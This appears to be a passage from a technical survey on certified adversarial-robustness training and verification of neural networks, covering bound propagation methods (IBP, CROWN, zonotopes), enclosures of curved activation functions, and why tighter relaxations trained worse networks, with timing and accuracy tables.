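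For a margin gᵢ between the true class and class i, the cross-entropy loss is

L = log S, with S = Σᵢ exp(−gᵢ).

The sum includes the true class, whose margin is 0. Loss fusion treats S as the output of the network. The exponential function is convex, so on any interval it lies below the chord between its endpoints. Replacing each term with its chord and adding the chords gives one linear function of the last layer, so the backward pass carries one row instead of K. The computing time is then of the same order as for an ordinary pass.

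The fused bound can also be tighter. Suppose two rivals have margins x and −x, with x anywhere in [−1, 1]. The older approach takes the worst value of each margin separately, which is −1 for both, and gets S = 1 + 2e ≈ 6.4, even though no single x makes both margins −1. The fused bound adds the chords of exp(−x) and exp(x), whose opposite slopes cancel, and gets 1 + e + 1/e ≈ 4.1, which is the true maximum. Xu and colleagues proved that the fused bound is never looser than the older one if both start from the same intervals for the margins.

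They timed an epoch of each method on four graphics processors, in seconds:

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | IBP | CROWN-IBP, no fusion | CROWN-IBP, with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 11.9 | 22.2 | 56.1 | 33.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.8 | 32.4 | 132.7 | 55.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, convolutional | 56.7 | 112.1 | out of memory | 163.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Wide ResNet | 133.1 | 407.7 | out of memory | 635.5 |

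With loss fusion, the linear bound took between 1.5 and 1.8 times as long as IBP on all eight combinations of network and dataset tested, and the ratio was no higher with 200 classes than with ten. Loss fusion also reduced memory use, from 43.7 to 18.6 gigabytes for the ResNeXt network on CIFAR-10. Without fusion, none of the Tiny ImageNet networks fitted into memory at the batch size used.

The improvement in robustness over IBP was modest. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the convolutional network reached a verified accuracy of 33.4 percent, against 30.4 percent with IBP. On Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, the Wide ResNet reached 15.9 percent, against 14.9. On the reduced ImageNet, the result was 8.7 percent, against the 6.1 percent of Gowal and colleagues.

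### Carrying linear functions forward

CROWN-IBP avoids the compute-intensive part of CROWN by using intervals in the hidden layers. In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) kept linear bounds in every layer and shortened the backward passes instead. Full CROWN goes back to the image for each layer, so its computing time grows with the square of the number of layers. It also stores a matrix of coefficients between pairs of layers. For one CIFAR-10 image and a small convolutional network with four layers, this took more than 12 gigabytes of memory.

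For each neuron, Linear Bound Propagation (LBP) stores two linear functions of the image, one that bounds the neuron's value from below and one that bounds it from above. To bound the next layer, it goes back through a single activation function and substitutes the linear functions already stored there. Each layer therefore takes one step, and time and memory grow linearly with the size of the network.

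The shortcut loses some cancellations, as the hybrid zonotope example shows. In that example, the network adds a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂ to get 2a₁, which has a true range of [0, 4]. CROWN combines the weights as it works backward, so a₂ cancels and the bound is exact. LBP replaces a₂ before the addition, using its upper line in one function and its lower line in the other, so the a₂ terms no longer cancel. It gives [−2, 5], compared with [−2, 6] for intervals.

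The phrase "linear in network size" also leaves out the input dimension. Each stored function has one coefficient per input coordinate, so an MNIST image requires two matrices with 784 columns in every layer. A zonotope for the full ε-ball also starts with 784 generators. LBP keeps the number of columns from growing with depth, but it still stores far more than the two vectors per layer that IBP uses.

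Lyu and colleagues used LBP to verify networks after training. One obstacle was that CROWN performed badly on IBP-trained networks, even though its bounds are usually much tighter. On one such MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, Zhang and colleagues had obtained a verified accuracy of 89 percent with intervals and only 35 percent with CROWN. The gap came from CROWN's lower lines. For a ReLU neuron with inputs in [−2, 3], CROWN's rule chooses a lower line of slope 1, which allows an output of −2, while interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0. Lyu and colleagues proved that with suitable lines, CROWN and LBP are always at least as tight as IBP.

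They trained with IBP and CROWN-IBP, combined with a new activation function that leaves fewer neurons permanently inactive. The function added 9 percent to IBP's training time and 51 percent to CROWN-IBP's. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the CROWN-IBP version reached a verified accuracy of 34.9 percent after 3,200 epochs.

### Fewer epochs

By 2021 a training step with enclosures took only two to five times as long as an ordinary step, but training was still slow because it needed so many steps. On CIFAR-10, Gowal et al. and Zhang et al. trained for 3,200 epochs, and Xu et al. for 2,000. The first 900 of Xu et al.'s epochs were a warmup, which consists of ordinary training followed by a gradual increase in ε. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang et al. (2021) kept the bound unchanged and investigated why IBP needs such a long warmup.

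They found one cause in the initial weights. If a layer has n inputs per neuron, the average width of the intervals changes from one layer to the next by the factor

(n/2) · E|W|,

where E|W| is the average absolute weight. Standard initializations choose weights of a size around 1/√n, because the positive and negative terms of an ordinary sum partly cancel. Interval widths add up without cancelling, so the factor grows like √n. For Xavier initialization, a common default, it is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n instead, which makes the factor exactly 1.

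The other cause is that IBP training tends to make neurons inactive. A ReLU that is inactive across the whole ε-ball always outputs 0, so its interval has zero width, and training can tighten the network's bounds by making more neurons inactive. Too many inactive neurons leave the network with little capacity to classify. Shi and colleagues added batch normalization after every layer, which rescales each neuron's inputs to a stable mean and variance. During warmup, they also penalized intervals that grew too wide compared with those at the input, and layers in which active and inactive neurons contributed very unequally. They phased out these penalties as ε approached its target.

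A seven-layer network trained using IBP with batch normalization, a new initialization and added penalties reached an average verified accuracy of 34.4 percent over five runs of 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With the same architecture and schedule, IBP reached 30.6 percent without these changes and 33.0 percent with batch normalization alone, so normalization added 2.4 points and the initialization and penalties together added another 1.4. The new initialization without the penalties did not help on this network. CROWN-IBP with loss fusion reached only 30.3 percent on the same schedule, apparently because it needs longer training.

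The penalties add some computation while ε is rising. During that phase, an epoch took 64.0 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 54.8 for plain IBP and 78.5 for CROWN-IBP. After that, all three methods run the same pure IBP. Shi and colleagues report that their method takes 9 to 13 percent longer than plain IBP and 12 to 23 percent less time than CROWN-IBP. On the seven-layer network, their method took 9,512 seconds, plain IBP 8,748 and CROWN-IBP 10,641. Their method was therefore 9 percent slower than plain IBP and saved 11 percent compared with CROWN-IBP, a saving slightly below the reported range.

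These differences matter much less than the schedule. Xu and colleagues' 2,000 epochs took about 58 hours of processor time, counting all four processors, and the 160 epochs took 2.6 hours. This 22-fold difference is the product of a factor of 12.5 from running fewer epochs and a factor of 1.8 from spending less time on each. The split is approximate because the two networks differ slightly and four processors rarely work four times as fast as one. Plain IBP had the fastest step of all these methods, but its original schedule of 3,200 epochs still took 45 processor-hours.

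## Closed-form and sampled enclosures of curved activation functions, 2018 to 2023

For a ReLU, three evaluations, at l, 0 and u, give the exact error of any linear approximation on [l, u].

The hyperbolic tangent and the logistic sigmoid have no straight pieces. Take tanh on the interval [−1, 2]. The chord between the two ends of the curve has slope

(tanh 2 − tanh(−1)) / 3 ≈ 0.575,

so we approximate the curve by the line 0.575x. At both ends of the interval, tanh lies 0.186 below this line, and at 0 the two are equal. Checking the same three points as for a ReLU would therefore give an error between −0.186 and 0. But near x = 0.78 the curve rises 0.204 above the line, and near x = −0.78 it falls 0.204 below. An enclosure built on the three points would miss values that the neuron reaches.

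From 2018 on, researchers enclosed curved activation functions by choosing lines whose error could be calculated with a formula, by searching for tangent lines, or by sampling the curve and adding a safety margin.

### A slope for which the two ends are enough

Singh and colleagues gave DeepZ separate rules for the ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent. An earlier zonotope verifier by Gehr and colleagues had a general rule for the ReLU that relied on a slow, imprecise operation for joining two zonotopes into one. The verifier did not cover the sigmoid or the hyperbolic tangent.

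For each neuron, DeepZ encloses the graph of the activation function in a parallelogram with two vertical sides and two parallel sides of slope λ. For an unstable ReLU, the area is

The value is (1 − λ) · u · (u − l) if λ is at most u/(u − l), and λ · (−l) · (u − l) if λ is larger.

The first expression falls as λ grows and the second rises, so the area is smallest at λ = u/(u − l), the slope of the chord. On the interval [−2, 2], a slope of 0 or 1 would double the area.

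For the s-shaped functions, Singh and colleagues chose a different slope:

λ = min( f′(l), f′(u) ).

An s-shaped function is steepest in the middle and flattens in both directions, so on any interval its slope is smallest at one of the two ends. If we subtract λx with this smallest slope, the remainder f(x) − λx never decreases. Its minimum is then at l and its maximum at u, and there is no peak in between to look for. Half the sum of these two values is the offset of the line, and half their difference is the error:

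μ₁ = ½ ( f(u) + f(l) − λ(u + l) ),
μ₂ = ½ ( f(u) − f(l) − λ(u − l) ).

The neuron's output lies in λx + μ₁ + μ₂β, where β is a new coefficient between −1 and 1.

The formula uses two function values and two derivatives. The derivatives require almost no extra computation, since tanh′ = 1 − tanh² and the sigmoid has a similar identity. Finding the line and its error therefore takes constant time per neuron. Multiplying the existing generators by λ takes time proportional to their number, whatever the slope. DeepZ also rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up so that floating-point errors cannot make the enclosure unsound. Singh and colleagues considered minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope instead of one parallelogram per neuron, but that would have required too much computation and prevented them from treating each neuron separately.

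DeepZ took an average of 133 seconds per image on an MNIST network with 88,500 hidden units, at a perturbation radius of 0.1. Evaluating a closed-form activation enclosure 88,500 times takes a small fraction of a second, so nearly all of that time must have gone into propagating the zonotope generators through the network.

The formula gives a wide error. On [−1, 2], tanh has slopes of 0.420 and 0.071 at the ends, so λ = 0.071, μ₁ = 0.066 and μ₂ = 0.757. The error of ±0.757 is 3.7 times the chord's, and the parallelogram has an area of 4.54 instead of 1.22.

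This is consistent with Singh and colleagues' proof that their enclosure has the smallest area, because the proof compares only enclosures whose output range is exactly [f(l), f(u)]. The chord enclosure has a wider range. At x = 2 it reaches 1.35, although tanh is 0.964 there and never exceeds 1. Koller and colleagues later proved that without the output-range condition, the chord enclosure's area is never larger than that of Singh's. Singh's enclosure therefore gives exact bounds for a single neuron, while the chord enclosure preserves more of the dependencies a neuron shares with its neighbors.

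For a zonotope, the second property usually matters more. Multiplying the shared generators by λ = 0.071 shortens them by 93 percent, and a new generator that no other neuron shares makes up for almost all of that loss. On [−3, 3] the slope drops to 0.01 and the enclosure is practically a box, which loses most of the dependence between neurons that a zonotope is meant to preserve.

### Tangents that take a search

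According to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), CROWN encloses an s-shaped curve between two lines when the interval spans 0. Each line starts at one end of the curve and touches the curve elsewhere, so the two lines and the vertical sides form a quadrilateral.

On [−1, 2], the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches it at some point d to the right of 0. At that point the line and the curve have the same slope:

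(tanh d − tanh l) / (d − l) = 1 − tanh² d.

Because d appears both inside and outside the tanh, no simple formula solves this equation, and the computer has to search for d. It can use bisection, which starts with the interval [0, 2] and repeatedly keeps the half that contains the solution. After 11 halvings, d is known to within 0.001. If the search stops early, the right end of the remaining interval still gives a valid upper bound, because a tangent slightly too far to the right passes above the left end of the curve.

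The search gives a touching point of 0.458 and a slope of 0.816. The lower line starts at the right end, touches the curve at −0.770 and has a slope of 0.582. The area between the lines is 1.11, slightly less than with the chord and about a quarter of the area in Singh's enclosure. If the interval lies on one side of 0, the curve bends in only one direction, so the chord and any tangent bound it without a search.

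Two 11-step searches are little work for one neuron, but they take about ten times as many function evaluations as Singh's formula. A zonotope also couldn't use their result directly, because it allows only one slope per neuron.

### Fitting a parabola

Any straight line leaves a large error on a strongly curved piece of the activation function. In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes*, Kochdumper, Schilling and colleagues (2022) approximated the function by a parabola instead. An ordinary zonotope can't represent the result, so they used polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients may be multiplied together. For example, the points (α, α²) with α between −1 and 1 form a polynomial zonotope in the shape of an arc.

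A ReLU with inputs in [−2, 2] shows the gain. Kochdumper and colleagues have a closed formula for this case, which requires the parabola to be 0 and flat at l and to reach u at u. Here it gives

g(x) = (x + 2)² / 8.

The ReLU lies at most 0.5 below this parabola and never above it. The error interval therefore has width 0.5, half the width with the best straight line. For tanh and the sigmoid, they fit a parabola by least squares to ten evenly spaced samples of the function on [l, u]. A second-order Taylor expansion around the middle of the interval would avoid sampling, but they found that regression usually fits better.

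We can carry out the regression for tanh on [−1, 2]. It gives

g(x) ≈ −0.155x² + 0.784x + 0.065,

and tanh minus g lies between −0.108 and 0.113. The chord's error interval was 0.408 wide, and this one is 0.220 wide. The ten samples only have to produce a good parabola. If they produce a poor one, the error bound grows, and the enclosure stays sound as long as that bound is correct.

Storing the better-fitting set takes much more memory. Squaring a sum of h terms produces h squares and h(h − 1)/2 mixed products, and each needs its own generator in addition to the original h. One parabola therefore increases the number of generators from two to five, or from 784 to 308,504 for a set with the 784 generators of an MNIST image. Kochdumper and colleagues recommend reducing the number of generators after each layer in deep networks, or using straight lines in some layers. They used parabolas in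 the first two hidden layers and lines in the rest for the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues had studied, which have six hidden layers.

### Making a sampled error sound

For a parabola, the largest error of tanh lies either at an end of the interval or where

1 − tanh² x = 2a₁x + a₂,

with a₁ and a₂ the first two coefficients of the parabola. This equation again mixes x with tanh x. Kochdumper and colleagues avoid solving it. They evaluate the difference d(x) = tanh x − g(x) at evenly spaced points, take the smallest and largest value, and move both outward by a margin δ.

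The margin has to cover whatever d does between the samples. The slope of tanh is always between 0 and 1, and the slope of a parabola is easy to bound on an interval. Subtracting one from the other gives a number M that the slope of d never exceeds in size. Between two neighboring samples at distance Δx, d can then change by at most M·Δx. If the spacing satisfies

Δx ≤ δ / M,

the margin δ is large enough, and the bounds are at most δ wider than the exact ones. In their experiments δ was 0.001.

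The sampling rule comes without a sample count, but we can calculate one for tanh on [−1, 2]. With the chord as the approximation, the slope of d lies between −0.575 and 0.425, so M = 0.575, the spacing is 0.0017, and the interval needs 1,727 samples. Using the regression parabola instead raises the number to about 3,280, because it is steeper at the left end, with a slope of 1.09.

The rule is more cautious than necessary. Every point of the interval is within half a spacing of a sample, so a spacing of 2δ/M is enough. The slope of tanh on [−1, 2] also stays between 0.071 and 1, which lowers M for the chord to 0.505. Together these two changes reduce the number of samples to 758.

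Curvature helps far more. The samples include both ends of the interval, so the only extreme values they can miss are peaks and valleys in between, and at a peak or valley the slope of d is zero. If the second derivative of d is at most C in size, d differs by at most

½ · C · (Δx/2)² = C · Δx² / 8

between such a point and the nearest sample. The second derivative of tanh is never larger than 4/(3√3) ≈ 0.770, and subtracting a straight line doesn't change it. Setting the expression equal to 0.001 gives a spacing of 0.102.

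| Bound on the difference, tanh on [−1, 2] with the chord | Spacing | Samples for a margin of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, rule of Kochdumper and colleagues | 0.0017 | 1,727 |
| Slope on this interval, half spacing | 0.0040 | 758 |
| Second derivative | 0.102 | 31 |

The gap widens at smaller margins. For a margin of 0.00001, the slope bound requires about 75,700 samples, while a bound based on the second derivative requires about 296. (We calculated these counts ourselves; they are not from the papers.) Some of sampling's poor reputation is therefore due to the conservative slope bound. The margin itself adds little error, since a margin of 0.001 widens the chord's error of ±0.204 by half a percent.

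Sampling isn't necessary when a straight line approximates the curve. The error can only peak where the curve and the line have the same slope, and in 2020 *PaRoT* found those points for the sigmoid by solving a quadratic equation. Sampling is more useful for parabolas and higher-degree polynomials, which have no such formula.

The published run times suggest that sampling is fast enough for verification. Kochdumper and colleagues mainly studied neural networks that control a physical system, where a verifier has to enclose the network's output again at every control step. These are some of their times, in seconds, for verifying a complete task. A dash means the tool failed. Verisig 2.0 uses Taylor expansions, and POLAR uses another kind of polynomial.

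| Task, activation function, hidden layers | Verisig 2.0 | POLAR | Polynomial zonotopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1, sigmoid, 2 × 20 neurons | 49 | 23 | 2 |
| B5, sigmoid, 3 × 100 neurons | 1,063 | 25 | 2 |
| B1, tanh, 2 × 20 neurons | 48 | 25 | 8 |
| B2, tanh, 2 × 20 neurons | – | 3 | – |
| ACC, tanh, 3 × 20 neurons | 1,512 | 312 | 2 |

The times for the other tools come from earlier publications, so differences in hardware may explain part of the gap, but it is too large for hardware to explain all of it. However, the systems in these examples have only two to six state variables, so the sets start with a handful of generators, whereas an image starts with hundreds.

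### One neuron's interval and the whole input set

This method samples each neuron's input separately over an interval [l, u], which comes from the zonotope and is already sound. The interval is one-dimensional however many inputs the network has. An MNIST network with 1,200 hidden neurons and 1,727 samples per neuron would need about two million function evaluations per image. For a fixed number of samples per neuron, the number of evaluations is proportional to the number of neurons.

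Sampling the network's inputs is impractical for images, although the same argument with a margin would work in principle. The method would cover the ε-ball with a grid of inputs, run the network on each, and add a margin for how much the outputs can change between grid points. The grid needs points in every combination of coordinates, so with 31 points per coordinate, a network with two inputs takes 961 runs. With only two points per pixel, an MNIST image takes 2⁷⁸⁴ runs, a number with 237 digits, so any practical sample of images covers only a tiny part of the ball.

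### Raising the degree only where it helps

A parabola can enclose a curved activation function more tightly than a line, and a polynomial of degree three or five should be tighter still. Ladner and Althoff (2023), in *Automatic Abstraction Refinement in Neural Network Verification using Sensitivity Analysis*, investigated how to use higher degrees while limiting the number of generators. A polynomial of degree o turns h generators into a number on the order of hᵒ. To keep the result to at most a million generators, the set entering a layer can have about 1,000 generators if the degree is two, but only 100 if it is three. Discarding generators to meet this limit enlarges the set, so using a high degree in the wrong place can loosen the enclosure more than it tightens it.

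The algorithm starts with a polynomial of degree one for every neuron and encloses the output of the network. If the enclosure contains no unsafe output, the proof is finished. Otherwise, the algorithm selects a layer, raises the degree of that layer's polynomials by one and encloses the output again. It repeats this until the proof succeeds or it reaches a maximum number of rounds.

To select the layer in which to raise the degree of the approximation, the method multiplies each neuron's approximation error by its sensitivity, which measures how much a small change at the neuron's input affects the network's output. Backpropagation provides the sensitivities. A neuron with a large error can keep its current approximation if it hardly influences the output. Raising the degree for the whole layer at once worked better than raising it for single neurons, because the highest degree in a layer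 already determines how many generators the layer produces.

The polynomials again come from regression. The algorithm sets the error to the largest distance between the function and the polynomial at evenly spaced points, plus a margin δ that the user chooses. Ladner and Althoff do not report the value of δ or the number of points used in their experiments.

The tests of the selection used random sigmoid networks with two inputs and 50 neurons per layer, with a maximum degree of five. On the deep networks, the method was up to a thousand times faster than raising the degree everywhere and gave tighter enclosures. Selecting by error times sensitivity gave the tightest result on all ten of the deepest networks. On the shallowest networks it did so only once, and selecting by error alone, or at random, did better.

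A more realistic test used an MNIST network with six hidden layers of 200 sigmoid neurons. Ladner and Althoff took ten images that could be verified using straight lines at a radius of 0.012 and increased the radius for each until this failed. The refined enclosure still verified all ten, in 48 seconds on average. In the six examples they list, the new radius ranges from 0.0125 to 0.0257. This is evidence that higher degrees help, but it doesn't show how much, because each radius is just beyond the point where straight lines failed.

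The trade-off between tightness and computing time is clearest for a network that stabilizes a quadrotor. With straight lines, verification took 15 seconds but gave no result, because the enclosure became too large after a few time steps. Refining the first activation layer once produced a proof and raised the time to 296 seconds. POLAR needed 1,533 seconds for the same proof. According to Ladner and Althoff, evaluating the output set takes the most computing time in their method. Finding each neuron's error faster would therefore save little time in a verifier of this kind.

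### Bounds for any activation function

All of these methods depend on someone working out the slopes and derivatives of a particular function. Many newer networks use GELU or Swish, which dip below zero before they rise and are not s-shaped. Paulsen and Wang (2022), in *LinSyn*, automated the work for arbitrary activation functions. Their method finds an upper line in these steps, and a lower line in the same way:

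1. Evaluate the function at evenly spaced points of the interval.
2. Solve a small linear program for the line with the least area below it that lies on or above all the sampled points.
3. Search for the place where the function rises furthest above this line, and shift the line up by that amount plus a tiny margin.
4. Ask dReal, a solver for nonlinear formulas, to prove that the line is now above the function everywhere. If the proof fails, shift the line up a little more and try again.

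For example, with samples of tanh at −1, 0, 1 and 2, step 2 gives the line 0.762x, which passes through the first three points. Between 0 and 1 the curve rises above this line by up to 0.082, and step 3 adds this amount. This method also uses samples to choose the line, but its soundness comes from the proof in step 4 rather than from a known bound on the slope. The solver keeps splitting the interval until it can decide whether the bound holds on each piece.

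LinSyn's lines were often much tighter than those of AutoLiRPA, Xu and colleagues' framework. AutoLiRPA can handle Swish, which is x times sigmoid(x), by bounding the sigmoid first and then the product, but this doesn't account for both factors containing the same x. On the interval [−1.5, 5.5], its lower line falls to −1.3 at x = 5.5, where Swish is about 5.5. On an MNIST network with Swish and 2,608 neurons, AutoLiRPA certified 34 percent of the test images and LinSyn 76 percent. With GELU the shares were 1 and 72 percent. The problem of a shared variable doesn't arise in language networks that multiply a sigmoid of one variable by a tanh of another, and there AutoLiRPA certified 93 percent and LinSyn 91 percent.

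LinSyn took 796 seconds for the Swish network, and AutoLiRPA took 15. Paulsen and Wang put the time for one pair of lines at less than a hundredth of a second, which is fast for a verifier. But at a full hundredth of a second for each of the 2,608 neurons, one image would take 26 seconds, and a single pass over the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 18 days. Koller and colleagues likewise considered evenly spaced sampling impractical for training, even without a solver.

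### Computing the bounds in advance

LinSyn computes its bounding lines while the verifier is running and starts from scratch at each neuron. Much of this work is repeated, because the best lines for a given activation function depend only on l and u, not on the network or the image. One could therefore compute the lines once, store them in a table and look them up.

A table for tanh might contain all intervals whose ends are multiples of 0.01 between −5 and 5, which makes 500,500 entries. At LinSyn's speed, computing them would take less than an hour and a half. For an interval that isn't in the table, the program rounds l down and u up to the nearest multiples. The stored lines bound the function on this larger interval, so they are also sound on the original one, though slightly looser because rounding widens the interval by up to 0.02. Inputs beyond ±5 need a separate rule, which is easy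 to find because tanh is almost constant there.

Precomputing a table is impractical for functions of two variables, such as the products in the language networks. Each entry would need an interval for each variable, so a table with the same resolution would have 250 billion entries and take almost 80 years to compute.

Training also needs differentiable enclosures. A formula in l and u can be differentiated directly, but a value from a table doesn't change until the interval crosses into the next entry, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Fixing this would require interpolating between entries and then showing separately that the interpolated line is still sound.

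## Why tighter enclosures did not train better networks, 2021 to 2024

Tangent lines, parabolas and higher-degree polynomials all use extra computation to make the enclosure tighter. A tighter enclosure lets a verifier certify more images. But networks trained on loose intervals often reached higher verified accuracy than networks trained on tighter enclosures, which took far more computation.

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) compared five enclosures in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. To measure the tightness of each, they applied it to an MNIST network given only ordinary training, plotted the share of test images certified against the perturbation radius, and took the area under the curve. They then trained new networks with each enclosure and certified each network with the enclosure used to train it. The last three columns give the percentage of test images certified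 for convolutional networks.

| Enclosure used in training | Tightness score | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 29.0 |
| Hybrid zonotope | 1.76 | 83.7 | 47.1 | 20.0 |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound to the end | 2.15 | 75.4 | 40.0 | 24.3 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 3.00 | 69.8 | 34.0 | 22.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 | 31.5 | out of memory |

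The loosest enclosure, IBP, trained the best network on all three datasets. The CIFAR-10 results are the weakest evidence, because IBP trained for 3,200 epochs there, while the two zonotope methods trained for 240 and relied on random projections. Results also vary by chance between runs. On a fully connected MNIST network, IBP reached 74.0 percent in the best of ten runs but averaged 70.7, close to the 70.5 that CROWN-IBP reached in a single run.

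The paradox also depends on the radius. At a radius of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the zonotope beat IBP on the fully connected MNIST network, 92.5 to 89.5 percent. Jovanović and colleagues note that the paradox rarely appears at such small radii.

Another objection is that the results depend on the enclosure used for certification. Most networks were easiest to certify with the enclosure they had been trained with. One exception was the convolutional MNIST network trained with zonotopes at a radius of 0.3, for which intervals certified only 0.4 percent of the images, zonotopes 69.8 percent and the tighter CROWN 74.0 percent. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) removed this problem by checking every network with the same precise verifier. On a small three-layer network, IBP still came first in all four settings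 tested, but by only about one percentage point at the two smaller radii.

### Jumps in the loss

If one enclosure is tighter than another on every network, its best weights certify at least as many images as the looser one's best weights. This is because the tighter enclosure certifies at least as many images when both use the same weights. The hybrid zonotope is tighter than intervals on every network, yet training with it produced worse networks. Gradient descent must therefore have settled on worse weights, even though better ones existed.

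Jovanović and colleagues traced this to two properties of the training loss, and the first is discontinuity. A network with one neuron and one trainable number w is enough to show it:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1].

For w between −1 and 1, the smallest value of y is always 1. The neuron's input ranges over [w − 1, w + 1]. If w is at most 0, CROWN's lower line is 0, and the lower bound on y is 1. If w is positive, the line has slope 1, and the bound is w. The bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w rises past 0.

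Suppose we train to raise this bound, starting at w = 0.1. The gradient is 1, so w increases and the bound rises slowly to 1 at w = 1. A small step in the other direction would have raised the bound to 1 at once, but the gradient gives only the slope at the current point, so it does not reflect the nearby jump.

The hybrid zonotope's bounds in this comparison jump for another reason. It replaces the output of an unstable ReLU with a new, independent interval from 0 to u, and switches to the exact relation once the neuron is always active. If two neurons both compute ReLU(x + w), their difference is always 0. But while they are unstable, the hybrid treats their outputs as independent, so its lower bound on the difference falls toward −2 as w approaches 1 from below. At w = 1 both neurons become always active and the bound jumps to 0.

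Ordinary zonotopes have no such jumps. Their slope u/(u − l) approaches 1 as l rises to 0 and 0 as u falls to 0, which matches the exact ReLU on either side. Interval bounds are also continuous.

### Bends in the loss

The zonotope nevertheless trained poorly, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to the second property, sensitivity. In the one-neuron network, the zonotope's slope is (w + 1)/2, so its lower bound on y is

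(w + 1)(w − 1)/2 + 1 = (1 + w²)/2.

This curve is smooth but has a local minimum at w = 0, where the bound is 1/2. From either w = −0.1 or w = 0.1, gradient steps that raise the bound move w away from 0. Intervals give the correct value, 1, over the whole range.

Each further layer adds to the curvature. Jovanović and colleagues shift the weights of the first layer by an amount δ along the gradient and write the output bound as a function of δ. With intervals, the function consists of straight pieces. With zonotopes or CROWN, it is a ratio of two polynomials, because the slope u/(u − l) is itself a quotient of bounds. They define sensitivity as the degree of these polynomials:

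- After the first ReLU layer the degree is 2.
- An affine layer adds up M such fractions, where M is the number of neurons per layer. Bringing them to a common denominator multiplies the degree by M.
- Every later ReLU layer multiplies the degree by 3.

The degree is 6M² for two hidden layers, or 960,000 with M = 400 neurons per layer, compared with 1 for intervals. A function of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. But 960,000 is an upper limit, and a polynomial of high degree may still be nearly flat, so we can't conclude from the degree alone that the loss is hard to minimize.

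Jovanović and colleagues ran a more convincing experiment, which changed the jumps directly. They widened the intervals before every ReLU. One version moved both ends outward by a constant ω. Other versions moved them by an amount between 0 and ω that jumped repeatedly as the bound changed. These intervals were always tighter than the first version's, but discontinuous. With ω = 1, the first version certified 80.0 percent of MNIST images, a version with one jump per unit certified 81.8 percent, and one with 1,000 jumps per unit certified 57.0 percent. With ω = 2, the version with 1,000 jumps fell to 11.3 percent, which a classifier that ignores its input can also reach. The benefit of tighter intervals outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but many jumps ruined training.

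They also modified the enclosures to remove the jumps or the sensitivity. Fixing one property usually worsened another, and none of the modified enclosures trained better networks than IBP.

### Enclosing less than the whole ball

Other researchers kept the intervals and shrank what they enclose. *Certified Training* (2022), by Müller, Eckert and colleagues, introduced SABR, which first runs a PGD attack and then passes a small box around the attacked input through the network. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) writes its loss as

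max of L_IBP(x′, τ) for x′ in the ball of radius ε − τ around x,

where L_IBP(x′, τ) is the interval loss for a box of radius τ around x′. The attack only approximates the maximum. The box can be very small: in later tuned experiments τ ranged from a tenth of the training radius on CIFAR-10 to four fifths on MNIST.

For the two-input network from the earlier sections, this method can give a much closer estimate than intervals over the whole ball, but it can also fall well below the true maximum. The output ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a true maximum of 2 over the ball of radius 1, and intervals give 4. If we treat the output as the loss and choose τ = 0.1, the attack might end at (0.9, 0), and intervals on the box around this point give 2.2. But if the attack starts at (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs are inactive and the gradient is zero, so the attack stays there and the result is 0.

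*TAPS* (2023), by Mao, Müller and colleagues, divides the network instead of the ball. It uses intervals for the first layers, then uses PGD to search the resulting box for the worst input to the remaining layers. The intervals overestimate the worst case and the search underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. A gradient connector passes gradients from the search back to the intervals so that both parts can be trained together. A variant, STAPS, applies the same procedure to SABR's small box.

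MTL-IBP is the simplest of these methods. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), by De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, defines it as the weighted sum

(1 − α) · attack loss + α · IBP loss.

With α = 0.01, the network above gets 2.02 if the attack finds the maximum of 2, and 0.04 if it gets stuck at 0.

None of these losses is a sound bound for the whole ε-ball. SABR's intervals are sound only for the small box. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 coordinates, a box with a tenth of the ball's radius fills 10⁻³⁰⁷² of its volume. TAPS has sound bounds up to the point where it splits the network, but the search it uses beyond that point may miss the worst case. In MTL-IBP, the interval term alone is sound, but the sum may lie above or below the true worst-case loss.

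A slower verifier produces the proof after training. Such verifiers typically use branch-and-bound, which De Palma describes as splitting the problem into subproblems, usually one where a ReLU is active and one where it is inactive. Each subproblem has one fewer unstable neuron, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has a proof, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

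### Training time and verification time

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retrained these methods under comparable conditions, using the same seven-layer network and carefully tuning the settings for each method. They certified the easy images with intervals and CROWN-IBP, and used MN-BAB, a branch-and-bound verifier, for the rest, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

They measure the computation per batch in units of T, the computation in an ordinary training step. M is the number of attack steps, including those of repeated attacks. For TAPS, K is the number of classes, and t is the part of T used by the first section of the network. The other columns give training hours before the slash and certification hours after it, converted from their measurements in seconds.

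| Method | Computation per batch | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.7 / 8.9 | 3.3 / 36 | 3.1 / 5.3 | 19 / 1.4 |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 1.6 / 0.5 | 1.5 / 7.2 | 7.5 / 53 | 5.8 / 5.6 | 56 / 3.6 |
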